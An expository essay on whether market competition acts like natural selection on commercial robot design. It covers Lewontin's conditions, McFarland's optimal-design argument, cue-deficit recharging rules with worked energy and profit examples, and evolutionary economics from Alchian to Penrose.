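# Market and Ecological Competition as Selection on Robot Design

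## What selection means for robots that are bought and sold

Robots built for sale go through something like natural selection, the process by which some kinds of animal leave more descendants than others. Buyers choose some models over others, and firms base their next models on those that sell and drop the rest. In *The point of view of a zoologist*, the Oxford zoologist David McFarland argued that market forces acting on successive versions of a robot must give all successful robots certain features in common. Robustness, speed of reaction, self-sufficiency and autonomy are natural candidates. Whether competition favours these four traits depends first on what "selection" could mean for a machine that firms design and sell.

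Two hypothetical cleaning robots cost the same and appeal to the same buyers. Model A drives back to a charging dock when its battery runs low, while Model B stops on the carpet until someone carries it to a socket. In the first year each sells 10,000 units. In the second year A's successor sells 15,000 and B's sells 5,000, so robots with a dock go from half of the year's sales to three quarters. This is market selection, a change in the mix of designs that happens because some sell better than others. A design's fitness is the number of units or successor models it leaves in the next period, relative to its rivals. A left 1.5 units for every unit sold the year before and B left 0.5, so A's fitness is three times B's. These sales figures don't show that the dock made the difference, since A may have sold better because it had a quieter motor or a better advertisement.

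### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual starting point is a summary by the biologist Richard Lewontin, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps the most commonly cited one. A population will evolve, Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, argued, while it meets three conditions:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
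- **Differential fitness.** Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- **Heredity.** The contributions of parents and of their offspring to future generations correlate.

Robots on sale can meet all three conditions for selection, which are variation, differential fitness and heredity. Model A has a dock and model B has none, which is variation. Differential fitness shows up in sales, in how many units still run after two years, and in how many are returned for a refund. Heredity occurs when engineers start the next A from the drawings, software, moulds and parts list of the last one, so that the new model resembles the old A far more than it resembles B.

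This can be called inheritance because Lewontin specified no mechanism and explicitly allowed that culture could carry the correlation as well as genes could. The variation does not have to be random either. Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988), which compares markets, living ecosystems and computer programs, points to technology as an evolving system in which people think up the new variants. The process needs trials and some way of discarding the failures.

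Selection can occur without scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster takes over the flask although neither deprives the other of anything. A young robot market could work the same way. If two firms sell every robot they can build, the one whose design is quicker to assemble gains market share without taking customers from its rival.

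Whether selection favors a trait also depends on the environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues copied RNA, including a variant that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary one every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so resistance brought no advantage. A dust-proof casing on a robot would presumably behave the same way. It could determine which design sells best to joinery workshops but make no difference to sales to offices, so a study of office robots alone would find no selection for it.

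The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes Lewontin's 1985 restatement of his conditions, which requires offspring to resemble their parents. His earlier version requires a correlation in fitness instead. Offspring can resemble their parents without that correlation. Suppose B's maker adds a dock to its next model. A's successor still inherits the dock, but not the advantage it gave A, because every model on sale now has one. The dock is as heritable as before, but selection for it has stopped.

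That example also shows that robots fit the biological pattern only loosely. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on whether natural selection will shape advanced AI, Boudry and Friederich call Lewontin's conditions a minimal definition that a process can satisfy to varying degrees. Following Godfrey-Smith, they judge how Darwinian a process is by several measures, including how faithfully traits are copied and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than accident. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, but companies borrow from competitors, and when borrowing is common, lines of descent mix and selection has less effect. Engineers can also replace a design wholesale, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. It is fair to say that robots undergo selection, but this leaves open how strong the selection is and how much of the result the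 engineers chose, as breeders do with domesticated animals.

### Machine, model, lineage, firm

In the example, selection could be acting on any of four things: the single machine on the carpet, the model, the design lineage (a series of models, each copied and modified from an earlier one) or the firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a distinction that covers part of this, which it attributes to the philosopher of biology David Hull. Interactors, such as an individual deer, meet the environment directly, and replicators pass on their structure in copies. The cleaning robot that collides with a chair leg is an interactor, while the design files are closer to a replicator.

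A robot's design can therefore multiply without the robot reproducing, because factories make the copies. Even systems that automate this work fall short of reproduction. Science News' *Robots making robots, with some help* describes work by Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack in which a computer evolved designs for moving robots and sent them to a fabrication machine, which formed them in plastic. Pollack called this only a step towards self-reproduction. Samuel Butler had already proposed in 1863, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, that usefulness to man plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He added that machines depend entirely on people to continue their kind.

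A robot and its design need to be considered separately because what is good for one can be bad for the other. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, note that an owner wants the most valuable work out of a robot and is indifferent to its lifespan, which they regard as a key difference between robots and animals. In their model, work is worth less the later it is done. If its value falls fast enough, as in a rescue, the best policy can be to use the whole battery on the job and never return to the charger. A design that followed this policy could sell very well even though every robot built to it would die on the job.

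A cleaning robot that lasts for twenty years gives its owner no reason to buy another. Its durability lowers the model's fitness if fitness is measured by next year's sales, but raises it if fitness is measured by the number of machines in use. A claim that competition favours robust robots therefore needs to specify which measure it uses.

Selection also acts on firms. In Miller and Drexler's scheme, firms and business ideas persist and spread in a human market, innovators and entrepreneurs supply the variation, and net worth measures success. Wawerla, in a thesis on when robots should work and when they should refuel, likewise substitutes economic success for reproductive success. But a successful design doesn't always make a profitable firm, and selection on designs can oppose selection on firms. Lewontin describes a biological case in the mould *Aspergillus*, where a mutant particle multiplies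 at the expense of the normal one inside the cell, but a mould with only the mutant particle dies. Something similar could happen to a robot maker if its cheapest model outsold all the others and the warranty claims then bankrupted the company.

### Where the pressure comes from

A selection pressure is anything in the environment that makes some designs leave more successors than others. For a marketed robot, the most obvious source is the buyer, who can select for a result or for a particular trait. The paper *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* illustrates the difference with the cheetah. Natural selection favored any advantage over rivals, and stealth or a different metabolism might have provided one instead of speed. By contrast, a breeder who wants fast animals selects for speed directly. Similarly, a householder who wants a clean floor leaves open how the robot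 cleans it, while a purchasing department that writes a maximum response time into a contract selects for speed itself. If all the robots it buys are fast, the contract is enough to explain why, and their speed doesn't show that fast robots win wherever robots compete.

When robots compete, the selection pressure on each design changes as its rivals change. Miller and Drexler distinguish systems in which the evolving things respond only to fixed surroundings from those in which they also respond to one another. In fixed surroundings, the selection pressure does not become more sophisticated. They describe a simulation of repeated bargaining in which a strategy of always cheating spread quickly while there were plenty of trusting partners to exploit, then went extinct once it had used them up. This difference matters most for reaction speed. A cleaning robot can be fast enough because the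 speed needed to pick up crumbs stays the same, but a robot that has to beat another to the same target may never be fast enough, because its rival can also get faster.

Robots also compete with human workers, so a robot can fail even when no other robot is on the market. If B needs twenty minutes of somebody's attention for every hour of cleaning it takes over, it saves forty minutes of wages, and those savings have to cover the entire cost of the machine. Where wages are low, both A and B may lose to a person with a vacuum cleaner. This competition selects most directly for self-sufficiency and autonomy, because a robot without them needs people to charge and supervise it.

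Robots also have to withstand their physical surroundings, including stairs, pet hair, damp and cold. Lewontin quotes Darwin's remark that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles for life against the drought, a struggle that involves no competitor. Similarly, dust in a bearing stops a motor whatever the owner thinks of the brand. But breakages lead to selection among designs only if buyers respond to them, through refunds, bad reviews and orders that go elsewhere. If buyers never learn which models break, dust will ruin many machines but hardly change the mix on sale.

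### Four traits that can come apart

Each of the four traits can occur without the other three, at least in principle.

| Trait | Definition | A machine with this trait and none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The capacity to keep working despite wear, faults, rough treatment and unfamiliar conditions | A sewer crawler that survives floods and knocks while an operator steers it, slowly, through a cable that also supplies its power |
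| Speed of reaction | The time from a change in the surroundings to the machine's effective response (shorter is better) | A delicate factory arm on mains power that snatches faulty parts off a belt by a rule its engineers fixed in advance |
| Self-sufficiency | The capacity to stay in working order over time by obtaining energy and other necessities without human help | A slow, fragile rover that recharges from its own solar panels while a person drives it by radio |
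| Autonomy | The degree to which a machine chooses its own actions without outside control | A slow, flimsy cleaning robot that plans its own route and waits for someone to carry it to a socket |

A robot needs more than the ability to recharge itself to be self-sufficient. The textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* excludes any robot that runs off a power cable and defines a self-sufficient agent as one that can avoid irrecoverable deficits. Its example is a robot that collects soda cans. Cans pile up while the robot is at the charging station, and if it stays there too long it can never clear the backlog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six cans an hour arrive around the clock and the robot collects ten an hour while working. It can then spend at most 40 per cent of its time away from work. At 50 per cent, it collects five cans for every six that arrive and falls further behind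 each day, no matter how reliably it finds the charger.

A robot with a dock still depends on somebody's electricity supply. Chris Melhuish and colleagues in Bristol tried to remove that dependence. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Self-Sustaining Robot* (2004), their EcoBot II drew its current from eight fuel cells in which sewage bacteria broke down sugars from flies. It was part of an effort to build robots that people could release and forget.

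Autonomy is the hardest of the four words to define. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, found no accepted definition in artificial-life research or the cognitive sciences. Some authors would call even a remotely controlled Mars explorer autonomous. Rodney Brooks used the word for untethered robots that carry their energy and computing on board, and Tim Smithers reserved it for systems that do their tasks "reliably and robustly". According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the most common meaning among researchers on human-robot interaction is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator, which is close to the definition in the table.

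If the definition of "autonomous" includes robustness, then the finding that successful autonomous robots are robust is true by definition and provides no evidence about markets. The soda-can textbook mixes the terms to a lesser degree. It counts self-sufficiency as increasing autonomy because a self-sufficient agent does not rely on another agent for energy. That is reasonable for describing a single robot but unhelpful for asking which trait a market favours, since a buyer who pays extra for a charging dock may not want a machine that makes its own decisions.

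Traits that are defined separately can still occur together in practice. Centauri Dreams mentions an 8.6-year round trip for signals to a probe. With that delay, an operator on Earth could not make the probe react quickly. Selection for speed would therefore also favor autonomy, even if nobody valued autonomy for its own sake.

### When competition explains a trait

Suppose that ten years from now every cleaning robot on sale has a dock. That alone would be poor evidence that competition put it there. Selection needs alternatives to choose between, as *Grades of Organization and the Units of Selection Controversy* (2022) puts it, and the differences between them must create different probabilities of reproductive success. For competition to explain the dock, models with and without docks must have been on sale to the same buyers, those with docks must have done better because of the dock,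 and their makers must have carried it over into later models. A correlation between the trait and success, which the Price equation of population genetics isolates, is necessary but does not show that the trait caused the success.

If A cost less than B or came from a household name, its higher sales are weak evidence that buyers wanted the dock, because price or brand could explain them. The cleanest comparison would be one firm selling two versions of the same robot at the same price, with and without the dock. Failing that, one can compare models of similar price and reputation, or follow a single model's sales before and after it gained the dock. Other features could also explain the sales. If the robots with docks also map rooms better, buyers may be choosing them for the mapping.

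A designer's decision is harder to rule out. Engineers may fit docks to every model because they like them, or because a supplier has started to bundle the parts with the battery, before buyers have had a choice. The trait then becomes universal without any competition over it. But a firm may also cancel B before building it because it expects B to lose. Competition has then shaped the outcome through the firm's forecast, though there is no failed product to prove it. Such a decision counts as evidence of selection only if the firm based its forecast on past market results, such as lost contracts or returned machines, and if firms that made the opposite choice did worse.

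## The argument from animal behaviour to marketed robots

Zoologists expect an animal's senses, limbs and habits to suit the food it lives on, because animals that fed less well left fewer young. McFarland expected something similar of robots whose makers compete for buyers. His argument in *The point of view of a zoologist* can be set out in steps:

1. Firms modify robots in successive versions, and market forces act on those versions.
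2. Any system, living or not, that can change in successive versions tends towards the best configuration for the selective pressures, or market forces, acting on those versions. McFarland called this the principle of optimal design.
3. Every real robot, as opposed to a laboratory toy, depends on certain resources to stay viable.
4. Markets reward similar ways of getting hold of those resources, whatever job the robot does.
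5. Therefore all successful robots will share certain design features, and the main ones will concern the availability and accessibility of the resources that keep them viable.

McFarland expected these features to appear in a robot's sensors, motor apparatus and decision-making. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, explains the two terms in the conclusion, availability and accessibility, as McFarland's models use them. Availability is how much of a resource there is, and accessibility is how fast the agent can take it in. For example, soup is more accessible with a spoon than with chopsticks.

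The premise that markets reward similar ways of getting resources is a reconstruction, but the conclusion needs it. Suppose warehouse operators prefer robots that swap batteries in seconds, while farmers prefer robots that run on sunlight. Each design could be the best for its market, and the two could have little in common beyond needing power. The four traits are also a reconstruction. McFarland's abstract comes close to mentioning self-sufficiency, but it doesn't mention robustness, speed of reaction or autonomy.

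Robots could also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to buyers. The Technium's *Evolution of Bots*, an essay which predicts that robots will evolve but not by natural selection, points out that gravity, air resistance, torque and friction steer designers towards common solutions. Any moving machine also needs energy, whether or not it is sold. McFarland's contrast between marketed robots and laboratory toys suggests a way to separate the effects of physics from those of market selection. Physics acts on research robots as much as on products, so the best evidence for market selection would be features that robots on sale share and research robots lack.

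### A night watchman that has to pay its way

In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), McFarland imagined a robot night watchman that identifies intruders, calls for help when necessary, and budgets its activities so that it has energy left for another day. He placed it in a market economy, where nobody buys a robot that doesn't pay for itself. The watchman therefore has to balance its budget in both energy and money.

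Animals also have an energy account. A bird uses energy to find food, and it also has to keep clean, build a shelter and feed its young, all of which take time away from feeding itself. Wawerla groups these other activities as the animal's work. McFarland and Bösser (1993), in *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, analysed animals, humans and autonomous robots as control systems with several tasks to perform. In all three, time and energy used for one task are not available for another.

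The money account has no exact counterpart in animals. Feeding its young helps a bird leave descendants directly, whereas a robot that patrols at night earns money for its owner, who may or may not order another robot. Wawerla describes a simulation in which Rolf Pfeifer, a Zürich robotics researcher, made this dependence on the owner explicit. Pfeifer used the Fungus Eater, a robot imagined by the psychologist Masanao Toda in 1962, which collects uranium ore on a distant planet and lives on the fungi there. Pfeifer's robot faced unemployment if it collected ore more slowly than its owner required.

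The money account must be kept separately for the customer and the maker, because a robot can save its customer money without supporting the company that has to build its successor. Slashdot's *Uber Hires a Robot To Patrol Its Parking Lot* reports that Knightscope rented out patrol robots for 7 dollars an hour, when a human guard cost 25 to 35. Customers usually rented two, so that one could patrol while the other charged. Yet according to a later Slashdot report, Knightscope has made net losses since it began in 2013 and has bought a firm of human guards.

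### Work, find fuel, refuel

McFarland and Spier (1997) described the two accounts as a space with one axis for energy and one for money. As Wawerla explains, the robot moves around this space in what they called a basic cycle:

- **Work.** Money rises and energy falls.
- **Find fuel.** Energy falls further while money stays the same.
- **Refuel.** Energy rises, and money falls if the robot has to pay for its power.

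The space has limits, which Wawerla calls a lethal hull. A robot that reaches zero energy stops, just as an animal dies when its body temperature goes too far out of range. The cycle can end at a different point from where it began. A profitable robot starts each round with more money than the last, but a robot whose cycle drifts towards the hull cannot keep going. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023), a survey, still uses this cycle as an example of how a robot's needs can drive its behaviour.

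Invented figures can illustrate why access to energy matters so much. Two robot watchmen each use 20 units of energy an hour while moving and earn 6 dollars an hour while patrolling. Each uses 90 units between charges, and a unit costs 5 cents. They differ only in how long they take to reach an available charger.

| Stage | Reaches a charger in half an hour | Reaches a charger in an hour and a half |
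|---|---|---|
| Work | 4 hours, 80 units, earns 24 dollars | 3 hours, 60 units, earns 18 dollars |
| Find fuel | 0.5 hours, 10 units | 1.5 hours, 30 units |
| Refuel | 2 hours, costs 4.50 dollars | 2 hours, costs 4.50 dollars |
| Left after paying for power | 19.50 dollars in 6.5 hours, or 3.00 an hour | 13.50 dollars in 6.5 hours, or 2.08 an hour |

If purchase, repairs and supervision cost 2.50 dollars an hour, the owner of the first watchman makes 50 cents an hour and the owner of the second loses 42 cents. Both robots could keep their energy balanced indefinitely, and an animal that lived like the second watchman might do well. But the second robot would lose its place in the market because it spends too long looking for a socket. This supports McFarland's emphasis on accessibility.

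However, the owner could solve the problem by installing more chargers. Self-sufficiency depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine, and Wawerla notes that a solar-powered robot is trivially self-sufficient in the arctic summer. If buyers find it cheaper to adapt their buildings, competition may improve the chargers and change the robots little.

Wawerla also objects that the cycle has no stage for the trip from the charger back to work. In the example, a half-hour trip back would reduce the first watchman's patrol to 3.5 hours and its earnings after power to 2.54 dollars an hour, leaving the owner a profit of 4 cents.

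### Choosing by cue and deficit

The basic cycle describes what a self-sufficient robot does, but the robot still needs a rule for when to stop working and look for power. McFarland and Spier used one that grew out of earlier work by Sibly and McFarland (1976) on animals. A deficit is how far the robot has fallen short of what it needs, in energy or in work done. Sibly and McFarland assumed that the cost of a deficit grows with its square, so that a large shortage is disproportionately bad. The agent reduces a deficit at a speed equal to availability times accessibility. A little calculus then gives the rate at which each activity lowers the cost:

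fall in cost per minute = 2 × deficit × availability × accessibility

The agent should do whichever activity gives the larger figure, and the 2 drops out because it appears on both sides. McFarland and Spier merged availability and accessibility into a single "cue", which the robot calculates from its current sensor readings. Under the resulting cue-deficit rule, the robot multiplies each deficit by its cue and does the activity with the larger product.

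Suppose the watchman robot has a work deficit of 4 and a work cue of 0.5, giving a product of 2. It can also see a charger, with a cue of 0.5. At an energy deficit of 3, the energy product is 1.5 and the robot keeps patrolling, but at a deficit of 5 the product is 2.5 and it goes to charge. If it passes right beside the charger and the cue rises to 1, the product at a deficit of 3 is also 3, so the robot charges opportunistically, like an animal that eats because food is in front of it.

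Wawerla points out a serious flaw in the rule. When no charger is in sight, the energy cue is zero, so its product with the energy deficit is also zero and the robot keeps working until it runs flat. Spier's remedy was an "ambient cue", a small value that represents the assumption that a charger exists somewhere. If this value is too small, the robot can still run flat. With an ambient cue of 0.2, the watchman in the example starts looking for a charger only once its energy deficit passes 10, and a battery that holds 8 units would be empty before then.

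McFarland and Spier programmed real robots with the rule, and Spier and McFarland (1997) tested it in simulation against four alternatives, in worlds that differed in how far the agent could sense and how the resources were distributed. The alternatives were:

- take whatever resource is nearest
- take the resource with the largest deficit, and search for it if it is out of sight
- take the resource with the lowest calculated cost
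- take the resource with the lowest calculated cost, but settle for the nearest one if that resource is out of sight

Spier concluded that the cue-deficit rule did very well in every setting and lost in only one, to the last rule on the list. Wawerla read the graphs less favourably, judging that the last rule did about as well overall and that taking the nearest resource did remarkably well for so crude a strategy. If quite different rules perform about equally, competition will not strongly favour any one of them, and successful robots could behave similarly well using different mechanisms. The simulations support McFarland's claim that decisions about resources matter, but give less support to the idea that one design must win.

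### How far the argument reaches each trait

**Self-sufficiency** follows most directly from what McFarland wrote, but the argument skips a step, because a robot whose owner brings it fresh batteries has excellent access to energy without being self-sufficient. Market forces favour a robot that recharges itself only if human help costs more than the robot's own search and charging time. If someone swaps the first watchman's battery every 4.5 hours, it can patrol without a break and earn 22.50 dollars between swaps after paying for power, compared with 13.50 dollars for the self-charging version over the same period. Self-charging is therefore more profitable only if each swap costs more than 9 dollars, ignoring the price of the spare battery. A guard on 30 dollars an hour earns that in 18 minutes, so a quick swap by someone already on the site would be cheaper.

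The argument for **robustness** is a reconstruction from McFarland's emphasis on viability. A robot earns nothing after it breaks down, and it can't recharge itself if it gets lost on the way to the charger. A watchman that reaches its charger 99 times out of 100 will be stranded about once every 650 hours, or every 27 days of continuous duty. The pressure should be stronger in places that people did not arrange for robots. Brooks set out to build machines that would run for long periods in such places, which change and already exist for some other purpose. A robot in a purpose-built warehouse can be less robust because the building removes many of the hazards.

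McFarland's premises favour fast reactions only in some circumstances. A robot that detects a charger sooner spends less energy searching, and if two robots need the same charger, the quicker one gets it. But in an extract from *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* on OUPblog, McFarland describes a robot sheepdog that has to match its pace to the flock. If it moves too quickly, the flock breaks up, and if it moves too slowly, the sheep may head off in a new direction. It must notice changes in the flock promptly, but it gains nothing by moving faster than the flock. The argument therefore favours reactions that are fast enough for the job, and faster ones only if rival robots keep getting quicker.

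McFarland used "autonomy" to mean something stronger than choosing one's own actions. In the definition Wawerla quotes, an autonomous agent's motivation and cognition are organised so that an outsider "cannot obtain sufficient knowledge to control" it. The cue-deficit rule makes a robot autonomous only in the ordinary sense. The robot decides for itself when to charge, which saves the owner an operator's wages, but anyone who knows the rule and the sensor readings can predict what it will do.

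A robot can be self-sufficient without being autonomous, like a solar-powered rover under remote control. But Wawerla argues that a high degree of autonomy requires self-sufficiency, because whoever refuels a robot has some control over it.

Learning is a more plausible route to autonomy in McFarland's sense. *Embodied Cognitive Science* treats autonomy as a relation between two agents, in which the less one agent knows about the other's internal state, the less it can control the other. A robot that learns from its own experience becomes harder to predict, so a buyer who pays for a robot watchman that learns the building could get a less controllable machine, even though nobody would choose it for that reason.

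McFarland describes two versions of a robot sheepdog. The simple version always keeps the flock together, while the "more intelligent" one leaves a lame sheep behind when the handler repeatedly orders it to speed up. The second robot departs from its usual rule, apparently because it has worked out what the handler wants. A farmer might well pay extra for this discretion, which would give the robot more choice over its actions but also make it easier to direct.

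### Where optimal design falls short

A design on the market competes only with designs that firms have built. A series of small improvements can therefore end at a local optimum, a design that beats all similar designs but not some quite different one. Suppose charging through the floor would be the best system for robot watchmen once buildings had the equipment. The first models might have to carry both the old and the new charging gear, which would make them heavier and more expensive than anything else on sale. They could fail for that reason, even if the finished system would have outsold its rivals.

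Firms can reach a distant design more easily than animals can, because they don't have to sell every intermediate version. But a firm has to guess correctly that the distant design is better and then survive long enough to sell it. Prices, wages and buildings also change in the meantime, so a robot lineage may still be approaching one optimum when the market starts to reward another. McFarland claimed only that designs *tend* towards the best configuration, which they can do without ever reaching it.

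The principle could also explain too much. If a robot is slow, one can always say that buyers must have wanted a low price. *The roots of rationality* mentions a lingering concern that, without clear constraints, researchers could explain everything as optimal in some form. Rahnev and Denison (2018) report the same complaint about research on human perception, along with the reply that critics single out a few papers. Their review covers eight classes of suboptimal decision, including poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy. So claims of optimality can fail, as long as researchers set the standard first. For robots, this means estimating wages, repair bills and energy costs, predicting which design should win, and only then looking at what sells.

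Stevens (2008) argues in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making* that fully rational decision processes probably do not exist in nature. This related objection is weaker because McFarland's argument does not require such processes. In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, he contrasted agents that explicitly maximise some quantity, such as pleasure, with automata that reach the best compromise automatically. A watchman with a well-tuned ambient cue can behave almost optimally without calculating anything about its profits.

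The owner's interest is a more serious problem for the argument. According to Wawerla, McFarland and Bösser held that the task is the only reason anyone invests in a robot. Toda had already reasoned this way about the Fungus Eater, for which fungus has value only because it lets the robot collect more ore, which has value in itself. A battery charge likewise matters to the owner only for the work it makes possible. For some tasks the owner does best with a robot that drains its battery completely, so not every successful robot needs to be viable. McFarland's conclusion holds best where the work continues for years and a replacement costs more than keeping the old machine running.

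The need to keep costs down also limits all four traits. If a robot must earn back what it costs, each of its features must too. Suppose the watchman robot breaks down every 100 hours of use and each repair costs 80 dollars, or 80 cents per hour. A tougher body that halves the number of breakdowns saves 40 cents an hour, so it is worth adding only if it costs less than that. Halving breakdowns again saves only another 20 cents. At some point further robustness costs more than it saves, and a sturdier robot will lose to a flimsier one. The same limit applies to a sensor that finds chargers faster but drains the battery all night.

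McFarland and Bösser's examples from nature are consistent with this, since they admired the moth's hearing mechanisms for being simple as well as effective. If the argument is right, robots will be as robust, quick, self-sufficient and autonomous as it is profitable to make them, and that level will vary between markets. Where repairs are cheap, for instance, successful robots should break more often.

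### What reviewers of the two books thought

McFarland and Bösser's 1993 book treated evolution as a designer and the design of robots for a competitive marketplace as an evolutionary process. In *Tin men in pinnies*, a review of the book for Times Higher Education, the Edinburgh robotics researcher St Johnston wrote that "this analogy takes us nowhere" and wondered whether it was a veiled insult to roboticists for relying on blind trial and error.

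The analogy may still help predict which robots will sell, though it is of little use as engineering advice because it leaves open how to build any particular part. Market selection also does not require blind variation.

St Johnston's criticisms of the book's household robot are more serious. The robot was supposed to wash and put away dishes and clean floors and windows, but he objected that the design only divided its time between these jobs and recharging. Each job was still far too hard for robots of the day, which couldn't tell plates from other objects in a real kitchen, let alone dirty plates from clean ones. Even recharging required the robot to find its way back to its base, and he considered reliable navigation extremely difficult. He wanted the robot's calculations to account for getting lost. The watchman's budget should account for it too, because a robot that ignores it will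 overestimate how profitable a distant job is.

St Johnston also doubted that weighing costs and benefits could cope with complex behaviour. The calculation was complicated even with four activities, and the authors accepted that a robot could consider only a few candidates at a time. They proposed a review procedure to narrow the choice, but St Johnston complained that they never explained how it would work. He accepted that the book was well argued and made useful distinctions, including some about what autonomy means. He also complained that it gave no example from a real robot to support the theory. McFarland and Spier partly answered this in 1997 by running the cue-deficit rule on physical machines, but their experiment involved only working and refuelling, which is much simpler than running a household.

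Bullock (2008), in *Do roboticists dream of intelligent sheep?*, reviewed *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* more favourably. He described McFarland's method as a mixture of behaviourism and economics, two subjects with poor reputations, and called it "a surprisingly defensible hybrid". In his view, McFarland could use costs and benefits to explain how a successful autonomous robot or animal has to balance its decisions. Bullock thus endorsed the energy budget and the reasoning behind it, but this does not settle whether competition among firms will produce robots that strike the balance well. He also noted that actual robots, current or future, were not the book's main concern.

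## Mathematical models of how a trait spreads through a market

A firm can end up with a well-balanced robot by luck, or by copying one that sold well, without anybody working out the best balance. The economist Armen Alchian thought competition could select successful firms without such calculation. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he objected that the textbook rule of choosing whatever brings the most profit gives a firm no guidance when each choice could turn out in several ways. He replaced it with selection by results, in which firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

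### Selection by profit

To pass Alchian's test, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, who may be far from perfect. He noted that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. If every cleaning robot on sale gets stuck once a day, a new one that gets stuck once every two days can earn its maker large profits.

In Alchian's best-known example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the stations move to another road, the traffic shifts there too, although no driver has changed route.

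He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that this didn't affect its hiring. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Robot makers could likewise say truthfully that they never thought about their customers' wage bills, even as robots that need little supervision took over the market. Interviews with engineers therefore can't rule out market selection.

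Survival is weak evidence of merit. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair stops once the scores are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A robot maker that has lasted twenty years might also have survived by luck, and nobody can judge this without knowing how many makers started.

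In Alchian's scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. Firms copy what successful firms seem to have in common, and an inaccurate copy occasionally works better than the original. How common a design becomes depends on how likely firms are to try it and how well it does once they have tried it.

For profits to shape designs over many years, successful firms must also keep doing what made them successful. If a maker chose its suppliers at random each year, selection could not improve that choice over time. The economists Nelson and Winter develop this part of the theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow routines, which Collins, in *Nelson and Winter's An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, calls the evolutionary economic equivalent of genes. Firms search for better methods by inventing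 them or imitating others, and successful firms grow at the expense of less successful ones.

One robot maker might routinely drop every new model 500 times before releasing it, while another stops at 50. If the thorough tester has fewer returns and spends the savings on a bigger factory, its routine will apply to more of the industry's output the next year. The other firm, seeing its profits fall, may look for a better routine and copy the longer test. Sturdier robots then spread both because the first firm grows and because the second changes its routine.

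Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that natural selection would make firms behave as if they maximised profit. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this claim in his doctoral thesis with simple formal models of an industry. He found that the conclusion depended on assumptions about several issues that Friedman hadn't mentioned. The same caution applies to McFarland's principle of optimal design.

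### Penrose's objection and Alchian's reply

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, criticized such comparisons with biology in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, her main objection was that firms, unlike organisms, plan. She argued that an analogy explains something only if the two cases have enough in common, and that a theory of the firm without human motives and decisions leaves out the most important cause. She also objected on political grounds, writing that treating the development of firms as a law of nature gives it an "aura" of naturalness and even inevitability, and diverts attention from ethics and public policy.

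Alchian answered in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". Levallois (2008) reports in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* that, according to Alchian, an earlier draft contained no biology and readers had urged him to add it as an aid to understanding. Levallois traces the argument's logic to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how a gas behaves without following each molecule. Alchian's claim is about the average across a population of firms, which can change even if no single firm does. He also made clear in his original paper that businesspeople act with purpose. He left foresight out at first to see how much could happen without it, then put it back.

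This reply supports the claim that profit sorts firms whether or not they plan, but it doesn't show that this sorting accounts for most of the improvement in what they sell. If engineers plan well, buyers choose from a better set of robots, and much of the progress happens before anyone buys. Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, gives planning a larger role than Alchian did. He concludes that only deliberate profit seeking, guided by entrepreneurs' judgment and calculation, is both realistic and able to fully support the long-run results of standard theory.

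Penrose's political objection also still partly holds. In the Chicago example, somebody decides where the petrol stations go. For robots, governments and building owners decide on safety rules, taxes and charging points, and different decisions would let different designs survive. Penrose later softened her position and praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics.

### Markets compared with living ecosystems

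Miller and Drexler treat planning as part of selection. Investors can help a firm reach a design far from its current one by funding a robot that loses money now, if someone has given them reasons to expect it to succeed later. Investors who judge well have more to invest next time, so a market rewards good foresight about designs as well as the designs themselves.

Miller and Drexler also argue that markets and ecosystems tend to produce different traits. The opposed interests of predators and prey lead to an arms race in what they call teeth and armor. Plants compete for light in the same wasteful way. Trees grow huge wooden trunks to rise above their neighbours, although a low, mossy cover would catch the sunlight without them. In a market, buyers and sellers seek each other out because both expect to gain. Robot makers may compete with one another for sales, but they do so by trying to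 serve customers better.

By this argument, a trait should spread through a robot market to the extent that buyers benefit from it. But buyers sometimes compete with each other too. Two courier companies that want the same customers might each pay for faster delivery robots and end up with the same market shares as before. As with the trees, each company would then need fast robots only because the other has them.

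Buyers must also be able to tell good robots from bad ones. Miller and Drexler expect fraudulent sellers to do well only until customers become wary, like the cheats in their bargaining simulation. Trademarks let buyers punish a maker that has cheated them, and testing organisations such as Consumer Reports let other buyers learn from one buyer's bad experience. Until such checks exist, a robot falsely advertised as running unattended for long periods could outsell one that really does.

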